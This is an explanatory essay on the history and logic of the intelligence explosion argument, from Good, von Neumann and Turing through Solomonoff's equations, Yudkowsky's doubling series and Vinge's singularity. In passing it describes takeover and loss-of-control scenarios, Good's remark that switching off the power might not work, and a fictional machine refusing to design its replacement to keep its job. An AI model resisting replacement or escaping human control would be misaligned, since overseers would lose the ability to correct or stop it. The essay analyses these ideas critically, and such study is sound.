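# The intelligence explosion argument: Good, Vinge, Drexler and their critics

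## The argument and where it began

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that happens because machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and gave it its best-known form in 1965. Over the following decades the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, and K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, each worked out part of what such a change might look like. They also wrote about what would become of people, since research done by machines might move faster than anyone could follow or correct.

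For most of its history the argument concerned machines that nobody had built, but it now concerns ones that companies use every day. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judge from preliminary evidence that an explosion is possible. They define it as AI advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. It adds that more data may not settle the dispute, because the opposing camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

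### The loop

People build a machine that is good at many things, including designing machines, and have it design a successor. The successor is better in every respect, so it is also a better designer, and it designs the next machine. People contribute less and less to the process.

The argument depends on the improved machine being better at designing machines. A better aeroplane is no better at designing aeroplanes. Computer chips are a harder case. Better chips run better chip-design tools, so the chip industry has had a feedback loop for decades without an explosion. Chan and colleagues raise this example and answer that engineers went on doing most of the thinking behind each new chip, whereas AI could take over a growing share of the thinking behind each new AI.

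In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes the basic argument from Good and describes the loop in much the same way, as generations of machines that each create more intelligent ones. In a later reply to his commentators, he added to the definition that the rise must reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above human levels. A loop that ran quickly for a year and stalled slightly above human ability would not meet that definition, though it would still matter a great deal to anyone living through it.

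Whether a self-improving program speeds up, holds steady or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose a program that searches for ways to make code run faster is applied to its own code, and it needs ten days to find a change that doubles its speed. The same amount of searching then takes five days. If the next doubling is no harder to find, it arrives on day 15, the one after that at day 17.5, and the whole endless series fits inside twenty days. No real program will do this, because easy changes tend to come first. If each doubling takes twice as much searching as the one before, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and doublings keep arriving every ten days. If each takes three times as much, the gaps grow to 15 days and then to 22.5, and progress slows even though the program never stops improving itself.

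If the generous version also includes a day of testing after each change, and a faster program can't shorten that day, the gaps between changes shrink towards one day and no further. Progress is still very fast, but it is no longer runaway.

Self-improvement alone therefore doesn't determine pace. Pace depends on how the designer's gains compare with the rising difficulty of the work, and on any steps the designer cannot speed up. The program in the example also only gets faster, whereas Good's machine was supposed to get better at design too. Given enough time, the program's first version could have found every kind of change that later versions find.

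### The terms

*Hardware* is the physical equipment, mainly chips. *Compute* is the computing power it supplies for training, running and experimenting with AI systems. *Algorithms* are the procedures that software follows, and a better algorithm gets the same result from less compute, or a better result from the same compute. Chan and colleagues count algorithms, data, code and research processes as software.

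The division matters because one kind of improvement feeds back into research much faster than the other. A laboratory can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once, but a better chip design has to wait for factories and data centres, which take years. Much of the current debate therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, driven by better algorithms on a roughly fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that such an explosion requires the feedback loop to be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. The paper holds that some version of the loop already operates, and it treats the loop's strength as the open question.

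*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres can form this loop together, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It rejects the narrower reading, in which one program rewrites its own code. It also argues that AI doing a growing share of a laboratory's work does not show that the process sustains itself, and that improving one component need not make the system better at research.

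*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement slightly differently. On this account, an AI agent that makes training cheaper has improved a product but left the research process behind it no more efficient, whereas recursive self-improvement uses the research process to improve itself. The distinction is useful but not quite clean, since cheaper training also lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

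*Returns to research effort* are the amount of further progress that each added unit of research effort produces. They usually fall as a field ages. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The variants of the invented program differ only in these returns. The usual measure, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When *r* is above 1, the simple feedback loop accelerates.

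"AI research ability" also covers two separate quantities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency as the research output it gets from a unit of compute on those tasks. Raising efficiency is like adding automated researchers, but it doesn't help with the tasks that AI cannot do. A laboratory with a million programmers and nobody able to choose the right experiment would be held up by that choice. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect, and the paper argues that gains in efficiency alone eventually run into it.

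### Three claims that travel together

People arguing about the intelligence explosion tend to conflate the claims that progress will accelerate, that the transition will be abrupt, and that humans will lose control of it. Any one of these claims can be true while another is false.

Acceleration means that AI progress speeds up because of AI's own contribution. For this to happen, AI must do enough of the research, and returns to research effort must not fall too quickly.

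An abrupt transition is one that happens too fast for institutions to adjust along the way. Progress can accelerate without being abrupt. If its pace doubled every twenty years, legislatures would have plenty of time to respond. An argument for abruptness therefore needs further premises about how steep the acceleration is, how long institutions take to respond, and how quickly ability inside a data centre leads to change outside it. On the last of these, Chan and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, allow that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time.

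Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built. An argument that this will happen needs premises about why supervision would fail and how the systems would behave without effective supervision. Even a very abrupt transition could leave every system obedient to its owner. Chan and colleagues rightly treat the erosion of checks on power as a separate danger from losing control of AI, because a small group with obedient superhuman systems would be frightening but would still control them. People could also lose control without any acceleration, by handing over one decision after another for fifty years.

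Philosophers have divided the argument in different ways. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, identifies three components: a quantity (for him the general intelligence of artificial agents), the claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and the claim that the acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history. This separates acceleration from its historical effect and leaves out control. Danaher (2012), in *The Singularity: Overview and Framework*, separates an "explosion thesis" from an "unfriendliness thesis", which isolates the question of whether the machines would be good for us. Both distinctions are needed because someone can show that returns to research diminish without addressing whether advanced AI would be safe, or show that AI is hard to control without establishing that it will arrive quickly.

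### Von Neumann and Turing

The fear that machines might displace people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk, begins with Samuel Butler, who in 1863 urged war on the machines before they became our masters. In Butler's account, people make all the improvements to the machines. The idea that machines might make these improvements themselves became easier to imagine in the late 1940s.

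The mathematician John von Neumann lectured on automata at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948 and at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He wanted to know whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann (1966) observed that two opposite answers both look obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and any machine that builds another must contain a full description of it and the means to follow that description, so complexity ought to fall with every generation. Yet living things reproduce without losing complexity, and over long periods their descendants have become more complex.

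He resolved the conflict by designing an imaginary machine that floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts. The machine has a builder that assembles whatever a coded description specifies, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller. The controller runs the copier first, then has the builder use up one copy, and finally attaches the spare copy to the finished product and releases it. If the machine is given a description of its own builder, copier and controller, it produces a second machine like itself, with the description attached, and nothing is lost. If the description includes another device, the machine makes that too. Later generations inherit a random change to the part of the description that specifies the extra device, but a change elsewhere usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

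Von Neumann concluded from this that machines below some critical size can only build machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build equals or machines "of higher potentialities". He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts but admitted he had no good estimate. Above it, he said, the process of synthesis, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

*AI Risk & Opportunity* says that von Neumann came very close to stating the intelligence explosion. His scheme has a threshold, and gains pass from one generation to the next. By "complication" he also meant how much a thing can do, which is close to capability. But nothing in his scheme designs anything, because the builder only follows the description it receives. If the offspring is more capable than the parent, either somebody wrote a better description or chance altered the old one, and chance alterations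 are mostly fatal. His word "explosive" also doesn't imply that later generations arrive sooner. His scheme is closer to evolution than to engineering, and he left open whether machines could build steadily more complex and more efficient ones. He raised that question in a manuscript he began in 1952, and noted that it needed a clearer definition of efficiency before an answer would mean much.

The word itself deserves some caution because the recording of the Illinois lectures is lost, the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages, and the editor, Arthur Burks, warned readers that he had edited the text heavily. The threshold is better supported, because the 1948 lecture, published in 1951, makes the same point without mentioning an explosion.

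Alan Turing discussed thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a 1951 talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He thought that once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that we should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Turing covers intelligence, speed and loss of control in a couple of sentences, but he leaves out the mechanism that would drive an explosion, which is machines designing better successors. *AI Risk & Opportunity* credits him with describing ways in which computers might learn and improve. A machine that learns does not necessarily design a better successor, though, and without successors there is no reason for one gain to bring the next one sooner. Turing also uses "therefore" to go from machines that outstrip us to machines that rule us,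 without a premise about what such machines would do or why people could not stop them.

Good provided the central step of the argument in 1965. He noted that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines.

### What the full argument assumes

To get from that observation to a rapid transition that people cannot control, all of the following have to hold.

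1. Designing machines is work that a machine can do better than the best people.
2. Faster thinking produces faster research, and does not mostly produce faster waiting.
3. Machines can generate designs and test them with little human help.
4. A better designer goes on finding better designs for many generations, without soon reaching a ceiling.
5. Each gain speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down.
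6. Shortages of compute, data and experimental results do not cancel the advantage of having more and better researchers.
7. The acceleration is steep enough, and reaches the wider world quickly enough, to outpace institutions. Whether one system pulls ahead or many advance together affects this.
8. Real AI systems, as opposed to imagined ones, take over enough of AI research for the loop to run.
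9. The resulting systems would act against what people want, or could not be relied on to do otherwise, and the speed of the transition would leave too little time to find the fault and correct it.

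## Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who broke German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and later worked with him on computers at Manchester. He published the idea of an intelligence explosion at least twice before writing the version that people now quote. The earlier texts contain some details that the famous one omits, including a definition of "explosive".

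### From the perceptron to the 1965 paper

In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM on the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple visual patterns by adjusting the connections between artificial neurons. IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Good described two ways to build an intelligent machine. Engineers could imitate the physiology of the brain, or they could analyse some intelligent activity and write a program to do it. He thought imitation might succeed even if nobody could say accurately what intelligence was.

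Later in the lecture, Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would "clearly occur". People would hand over every problem of science and technology to the machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

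Three years later, Good (1962) described a route to such a machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a far larger and more economical one.

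The time natural selection took to produce something is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, since a designer might find it much easier or much harder. But Good kept the general idea that the early stages are the hard ones. By 1965 he had replaced the lizard with an ape as his comparison, and he expected matching the ape's intelligence to be most of the struggle. He thought a baby's early grasp of sights and sounds was more remarkable than anything it learns later.

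*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) grew out of talks that Good gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to electrical engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. The volume containing the paper has a 1965 copyright date, but bibliographies sometimes list it as Good (1966).

Good's IBM lecture came before all the events that Barrat's popular account connects with the origin of the idea, and Good himself cited a book review he had published in 1951 as an earlier statement of it. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on the dangers of AI, Barrat says that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960. He also suggests that the Cuban missile crisis and the Kennedy assassination may have been on Good's mind as he created the concept.

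### The famous passage, step by step

The argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
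5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Someone can accept Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and still doubt that anybody will ever build one, and Good spends most of the paper on that doubt. His claim that designing machines is an intellectual activity is hard to deny, but it leaves out the building and testing that engineers also have to do.

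Good's definition and his claim about design imply that an ultraintelligent machine would be a far better designer than any person. If by "even better machines" he meant better than anything people could design, he is right by definition that it could design them. If he meant better than the machine itself, as an explosion requires, he needs a further premise. A fairly good one is that people designed the first machine and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work unless they happened to hit on the best design within reach. This makes one further generation likely, though it isn't a deduction. The argument is weaker for the generation after that, because its designer would have to improve on a machine's design rather than a human one.

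The step from "could design even better machines" to "explosion" is almost entirely empirical, and Good gives no argument for it beyond the word "unquestionably". His conclusion requires that someone ask for the better machine, or that the machine design one on its own initiative. The improvements must also be large, come quickly and continue for many generations.

Endless improvement does not guarantee large improvement. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability. It designs a successor that scores 150, the next scores 175, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but none ever reaches 200. Good's definition does not rule this out. Chalmers later wrote out some of the missing premises, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quotes Good's paragraph at the start of an analysis of "growth rates of cognitive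 reinvestment", the quantity Good left out.

Good addressed a machine's possible reluctance to design its own replacement. In a science fiction story he mentions, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This answer works if the machine objects only to being replaced, but it fails if the machine is indifferent to improvement or if changing itself would endanger something it values. Adding equipment to a machine is also not the same as improving its design, and each addition costs money.

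The conclusion is easier to defend in the 1962 essay, because Good defines "explosive" there as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". One generation of machines like the educated baby Newton, in large enough numbers, might bring about such an explosion without an endless chain of successors, provided that a shortage of good thinking is the main thing holding science back. One of Good's co-editors questioned this in a note printed at the end of the essay, saying that certain scientific problems could hold up even an excellent machine for a very long time. The co-editor's example, psychical research, now seems a poor choice, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

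Two of Good's most quoted conclusions don't depend on an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would leave human intelligence far behind because Good defined it that way. And if it surpasses every human inventor, people could leave inventing to it even if it never designed a successor, provided they could get enough of its time at an affordable price. A single machine that was very expensive to run would work on a few important problems and leave the rest to human inventors.

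### What the machine would cost and what it would be worth

The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good never argues for this directly. He comes closest when he says that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. Barrat takes these problems to be dangers such as war, pollution and the nuclear arms race, and the word "early" suggests that Good did have an urgent danger in mind.

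In his 1962 essay, Good hinted at how machines might help with the problem of war. If America and Russia built the first two, he wrote, the machines would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into a single machine, "a possible route to world government". He wanted there to be only one machine eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. His tone is playful, and he doesn't explain why machines built by rival powers would want to merge.

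Good estimated the machine's value by comparing it with John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world the economist C. F. Carter had put at £100,000 million or more. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more and suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much. Simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought that even this might be hard to raise without building the machine first.

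On these figures the machine would cost a billionth of what it might be worth, so a gamble with one chance in a billion of success would break even. But Good also says that the "sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might be worth a megakeynes or might do harm on the same scale, and he mentions that the human race might become redundant. If the sign is unknown, the calculation no longer supports building the machine, because a small chance of a vast benefit justifies the expense only if it doesn't come with a small chance of a vast loss. Good nonetheless goes on to discuss funding as though the sign were positive.

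Good's estimate of the cost of ultraintelligence matters more to the argument. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If he was right, nobody would stop at the human level for long. The 1965 paper gives no calculation for the figure, which looks like a more cautious version of the earlier guess that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than a baby.

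### The brain theory and the route to the machine

Most of the paper is about how brains store memories and meanings. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and he wanted a theory that would help people design it.

Good began with the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea of a *cell assembly*, a large group of neurons that fire together for about half a second, suppressing activity in the rest of the cortex. An assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase. He added *subassemblies*, smaller and more tightly connected groups inside an assembly. These typically keep firing for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. A person's next thought then depends on sensory input, the active assembly, and the subassemblies still firing from earlier thoughts.

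Reciting the digits of pi shows how this would work. Someone who knows 500 digits can't work out the next digit from the last one alone, because a 6 may be followed by different digits in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in those 500, the last six always determine the next one, so 415926 leads to 5. Good supposed that each digit's assembly leaves behind subassemblies that die out at different times. Those still active would record which digits came recently and in what order, and together they would activate the assembly for the next digit.

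Good defined the meaning of a statement to a listener as the difference it makes to the thoughts that can follow. To measure this, he took the probability that a given assembly will fire next if the listener has heard that the statement is true, divided it by the probability if the listener has heard that it is false, and took the logarithm of the result. Repeating this for every assembly and every train of thought gives the whole meaning. He did not compare hearing the statement with hearing nothing, because the result would depend on how far the listener already believed the statement, and prior belief shouldn't change what it means.

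Good thought that the function of meaning was economy. Suppose there are a hundred ways to word each idea. A brain that stored every wording separately would need 10,000 links to connect two ideas, whereas a brain that stored meanings would need one. An artificial brain would be too expensive for its builders to ignore this saving, which is why Good's paper on ultraintelligence discusses semantics at such length.

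The theory does not support the argument for an intelligence explosion because it concerns only the first ultraintelligent machine. Such machines would design all the later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Good had a fairly definite picture of the first ultraintelligent machine. Millions of its parts would work at once. Its artificial neurons might connect through tiny radio transmitters and receivers, with finer tuning making a connection stronger. A connection that contributed to a successful result would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and an unused connection would have a small chance of becoming one step weaker. An ordinary computer would do the routine calculation. The machine would have something like eyes and limbs, because a human teacher would find a robot easier to instruct. It would learn language as a child does,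 through reward and correction.

Its designers would not need to understand everything about it. Good thought that money and complexity could substitute for ingenuity, so a carelessly designed machine with ten trillion components might be as good as a well-designed one with a billion. This idea has held up much better than the radios. Modern AI systems are large neural networks that learn their connection strengths, and their builders have relied heavily on scale. Good also acknowledged that a machine made of reliable parts might need less parallel operation.

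Good was willing to substitute money for ingenuity, but he didn't discuss how this would affect the explosion. If people reach ultraintelligence by spending heavily on a careless design, the machine will have plenty of waste to remove, so its first improvements might come easily. Those improvements would be little evidence of how hard further improvement becomes once the waste is gone.

### The forecast

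Good concluded that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would set off an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". The later paper has a slower timetable, in which people and computers working closely together achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further development. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still predicted the machine within a few decades.

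The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. A forecast at slightly better than even odds fails almost half the time, so this one failure is only weak evidence against Good's judgement, although his guess of 1978 makes his record look worse. Together, the two dates suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. He was optimistic because he expected electronic parts to work about a million times faster than neurons. They did become extremely fast, but speed was not enough to produce an ultraintelligent machine.

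The conditional argument is about what would happen if people built an ultraintelligent machine, so a century in which nobody built one can't refute it. People who admire Good's foresight sometimes forget that going decades without a test doesn't support the argument either.

The failed forecast has some indirect bearing on the explosion. Good was confident about both the date and what would follow because he thought intelligence was fairly easy to increase once a machine had the basic equipment. In 1962 he had considered the possibility that machines would never match gifted humans. In that case, he wrote, the main hope for an explosion in science would lie in specially bred men and women, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The slow progress of the following decades shows that many very able people can work on machine intelligence for a long time and find it harder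 than they expected, though it doesn't show that there is a ceiling. A machine that took over their work would face problems of the same kind. How much this weakens the case for an explosion depends on how much faster the machine would solve them, which Good never estimated.

### "Survival" and "extinction"

Good later came to doubt his opening sentence. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. According to Barrat, Good wrote one in the third person, and nobody read it out at the ceremony. In it Good recalled his claim, made "during the Cold War", that the survival of man depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called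 people lemmings.

The evidence for this is decent but thin. Barrat got the document from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about thirty years, who had already told him that Good had changed his mind. The IEEE Computer Society confirms the award and its date, but the document's wording comes from Barrat's transcription of Pendleton's copy. In 2005 Virginia Tech, where Good had been a professor, reissued the start of the 1965 paper with his original "survival" sentence. This is only weak evidence against Barrat's account, since reprints normally keep the old text and Good had offered the correction in a private biography.

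The note also fits what Good had been writing for decades. He had mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1965 he had written that it was uncertain whether the outcome would be good or bad. In 1970 he called for an association to deal with the dangers, and *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes his warning from the same year that switching off the power might not work. By 1998 he had changed his mind about which outcome was more likely, though he put it mildly with the word "suspects". Barrat's summary, that Good believed the explosion "wouldn't end well", is a little firmer than the note.

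In the quoted note, Good still expected the machines to outgrow people, and he did not withdraw the explosion argument. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines joining together to settle their countries' rivalry. By 1998 he was pessimistic because he thought rivalry between countries would prevent people from keeping any such machine under control.

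## Solomonoff and Vinge on speed and prediction

Good never said how much faster research would go once machines took it over. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff quantified the speedup with a pair of equations that go to infinity at a date that can be calculated. Vernor Vinge, writing in 1983 and again in 1993, was less concerned with the date than with how little people could know about the world after it.

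### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff was at the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, where artificial intelligence got its name. In 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a general method of predicting from data, as Grace Solomonoff (2026) recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*. A quarter of a century later, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, marked out the past and future of the field with seven milestones:

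- A: the Dartmouth meeting itself.
- B: a general theory of problem solving, covering even the kinds that people call creative.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and store what it learns in a usable form.
- E: a machine that solves problems about as well as a human in the fields it was designed for.
- F: a machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
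- G: a machine with many times that capacity.

He thought B was the bottleneck and might take from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Few people worked on general theory, and the commercial success of expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's knowledge) was drawing graduate students away from it. C and D might follow in as little as five or ten years, and E a few years after that. His likelier range puts E between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s.

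Solomonoff's predicted order of milestones hasn't matched events well. Today's language models read almost any English text and write a great deal of code, but nobody produced a general theory of problem solving first. He did correctly predict that a machine would come to understand English by learning the meanings of words, which he thought shift too subtly with context for anyone to program by hand.

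After milestone E, progress comes largely from copying the first machine. Training that machine is expensive, but its owners can cheaply transfer its memory to the next one. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand people actually advance computer science. He allowed about ten years to build ten thousand duplicates of the first machine, which would achieve milestone F.

### The infinity point

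For the step from F to G, Solomonoff modeled how the research community and the price of computing affect each other. The size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, is *c*, and computing power per dollar is *x*. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and *t* is the time in years.

The community grows according to how much money goes in and how much computing the money buys:

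d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

This treats computing power and researchers as the same thing, so doubling the hardware doubles the number of scientists, and they start work as soon as someone pays for them.

Computing gets cheaper according to the size of the community:

d ln *x*/d*t* = *Ac*

Because it uses a logarithm, the equation describes percentage improvement. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years, so he set *A* at (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733, which gives that rate when *c* is 1. When *c* is 2, a doubling takes two years. The equation assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last. Computer hardware has shown diminishing returns, which would break this assumption.

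Neither equation is alarming alone. If the community stays at its human size, the price of computing halves every four years for ever. If the price never changes, constant spending adds the same number of machine researchers every year. Together the equations form a loop, because cheaper computing buys more researchers and more researchers make computing cheaper. The price equation can also be written d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. Since *Rx* is the growth rate of *c*, it follows that *R* d*x*/d*t* = *Ac* d*c*/d*t*. Integrating from the starting values gives *Rx* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2, and therefore

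d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

Money at compound interest grows in proportion to its size, so it doubles at regular intervals and is finite on every date. If a quantity grows in proportion to its square, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. For any positive *R*, Solomonoff's *c* approaches infinity at some time *T*, which he called the "infinity point".

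He gave *T* as 4.62 years for *R* = 1, 11.11 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.51 years for *R* = 0.01. Integrating his equation gives slightly shorter times of about 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years. An *R* of 1 means spending enough each year, at starting prices, to buy computing equal to that of the whole human community. Spending a hundredth as much delays the infinity point by only about 17 years, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

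Solomonoff then guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, the total would fall to $100 million in forty years, or about 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would make *R* equal to 0.1, and the infinity point would follow about eleven years later, around 2036.

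Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity in his equations. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations stop being valid as the point approaches. He identified the continued fall in the cost of computing as the critical assumption. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. He concluded only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, which is enough to reach milestone G.

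That is less cautious than it sounds, because most of the hundredfold growth comes in the part of the curve that Solomonoff distrusted. With *R* at 0.1, the community takes more than five years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold. It then grows tenfold again in about a year, reaching a hundred times its original size with about six weeks left. In that year the price of computing has to fall by a factor of a hundred, which would take more than 26 years at the 1985 rate. Somebody would have to design several generations of chips, build the factories and install the products in the same year.

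Even if the machines did nothing to make computing cheaper, and its price just kept halving every four years, the same spending would produce a hundredfold community in about thirty years, rather than the eleven it takes when the machines also help lower the price. Someone who rejects the infinity point can therefore still expect the larger community, provided that computing keeps getting cheaper and that machines of human ability exist to run on it.

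Solomonoff's loop also differs from Good's. All the machines in his equations are equally intelligent, and the community grows only because machines become cheaper and more numerous. The equations do not include Milestone C, the machine that improves itself. Solomonoff moved closer to Good in an afterthought to the paper, suggesting that multiplying a machine's capacity by *n* would multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*, because the parts of one machine could share everything in full detail, whereas two scientists have to communicate through speech. He thought this would partly offset another possible error, an underestimate of the cost of human-equivalent hardware by a factor of 3 to 10.

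Solomonoff expected a scientific community a hundred times larger to do a century's work in a year. The previous century had produced relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers, and he asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. His estimate holds only if scientists can do all this work in parallel, but much of it depends on earlier results, as the design of the laser depended on quantum theory.

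Solomonoff hoped the machines would help people to cope. They could explain each new technology, and he thought people would be foolish to use one the machines could not make intelligible. They could also predict the results of social action much better than anyone had before. But he recognized that publishing a prediction can change what people do, so sometimes no public prediction would be correct. In other cases, any of several predictions would come true if published, and many people might be hurt under one and nobody under another. The machine would then need ethical guidelines for choosing among them, or a human intermediary would have to decide which to publish.

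### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky gave the simplest version of the calculation in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). If computing speed doubles every two years and computers as intelligent as people take over the research, the first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they experience one calendar year as two *subjective* years, and the second doubling takes one year. The next two take six months and three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4. In a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology, he concluded that computer power "goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence".

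This version no longer depends on money or the size of the community. It assumes only that every doubling takes the same two years of thought and that the researchers never have to wait for anything else. The imaginary program that sped up its own code followed the same series, in days instead of years.

No real process can complete the sum, because each term stands for a new generation of computers that somebody has to make. After twenty doublings, the machines are about a million times faster than at first, and only two minutes of the four years remain. The next generation has to go from first idea to working hardware in one minute. Signals inside a computer cannot travel faster than light, and its parts cannot shrink indefinitely, so the doublings must eventually stop. Well before that, the time needed to make the chips would limit the rate of progress, as the day of testing did for the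 imaginary program. The sum therefore can't show how fast progress would become, since that depends on which limit comes first.

Readers of the list objected at once. The economist Robin Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered that computer power is not the same as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument for the doubling. Another message in the thread replied that computers in this scenario already match human intelligence, so greater speed would be enough. Eugene Leitl (1996), under the same heading, denied that computer power was doubling every two years. He thought the technology was already close to saturation, and he noted that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. His claim about saturation has not held up over the following thirty years, but his point about memory is still a fair warning that a computer's speed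 isn't a single number.

### Vinge's singularity

Yudkowsky called his infinite limit a singularity, the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Vinge had already used the word differently in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The piece says that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). The comparison is with physics, where the known laws fail at the centre of a black hole and so can't be used to predict what happens there. Vinge thought the problem already troubled science fiction writers, because it made realistic stories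 about an interstellar future impossible.

Vinge set out the full argument ten years later, in a 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. The essay, which also circulates as *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was influenced by Drexler. It cites his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and disputes his view that people could safely confine a superhuman machine. It cannot have influenced Drexler's own discussion, which dates from 1989.

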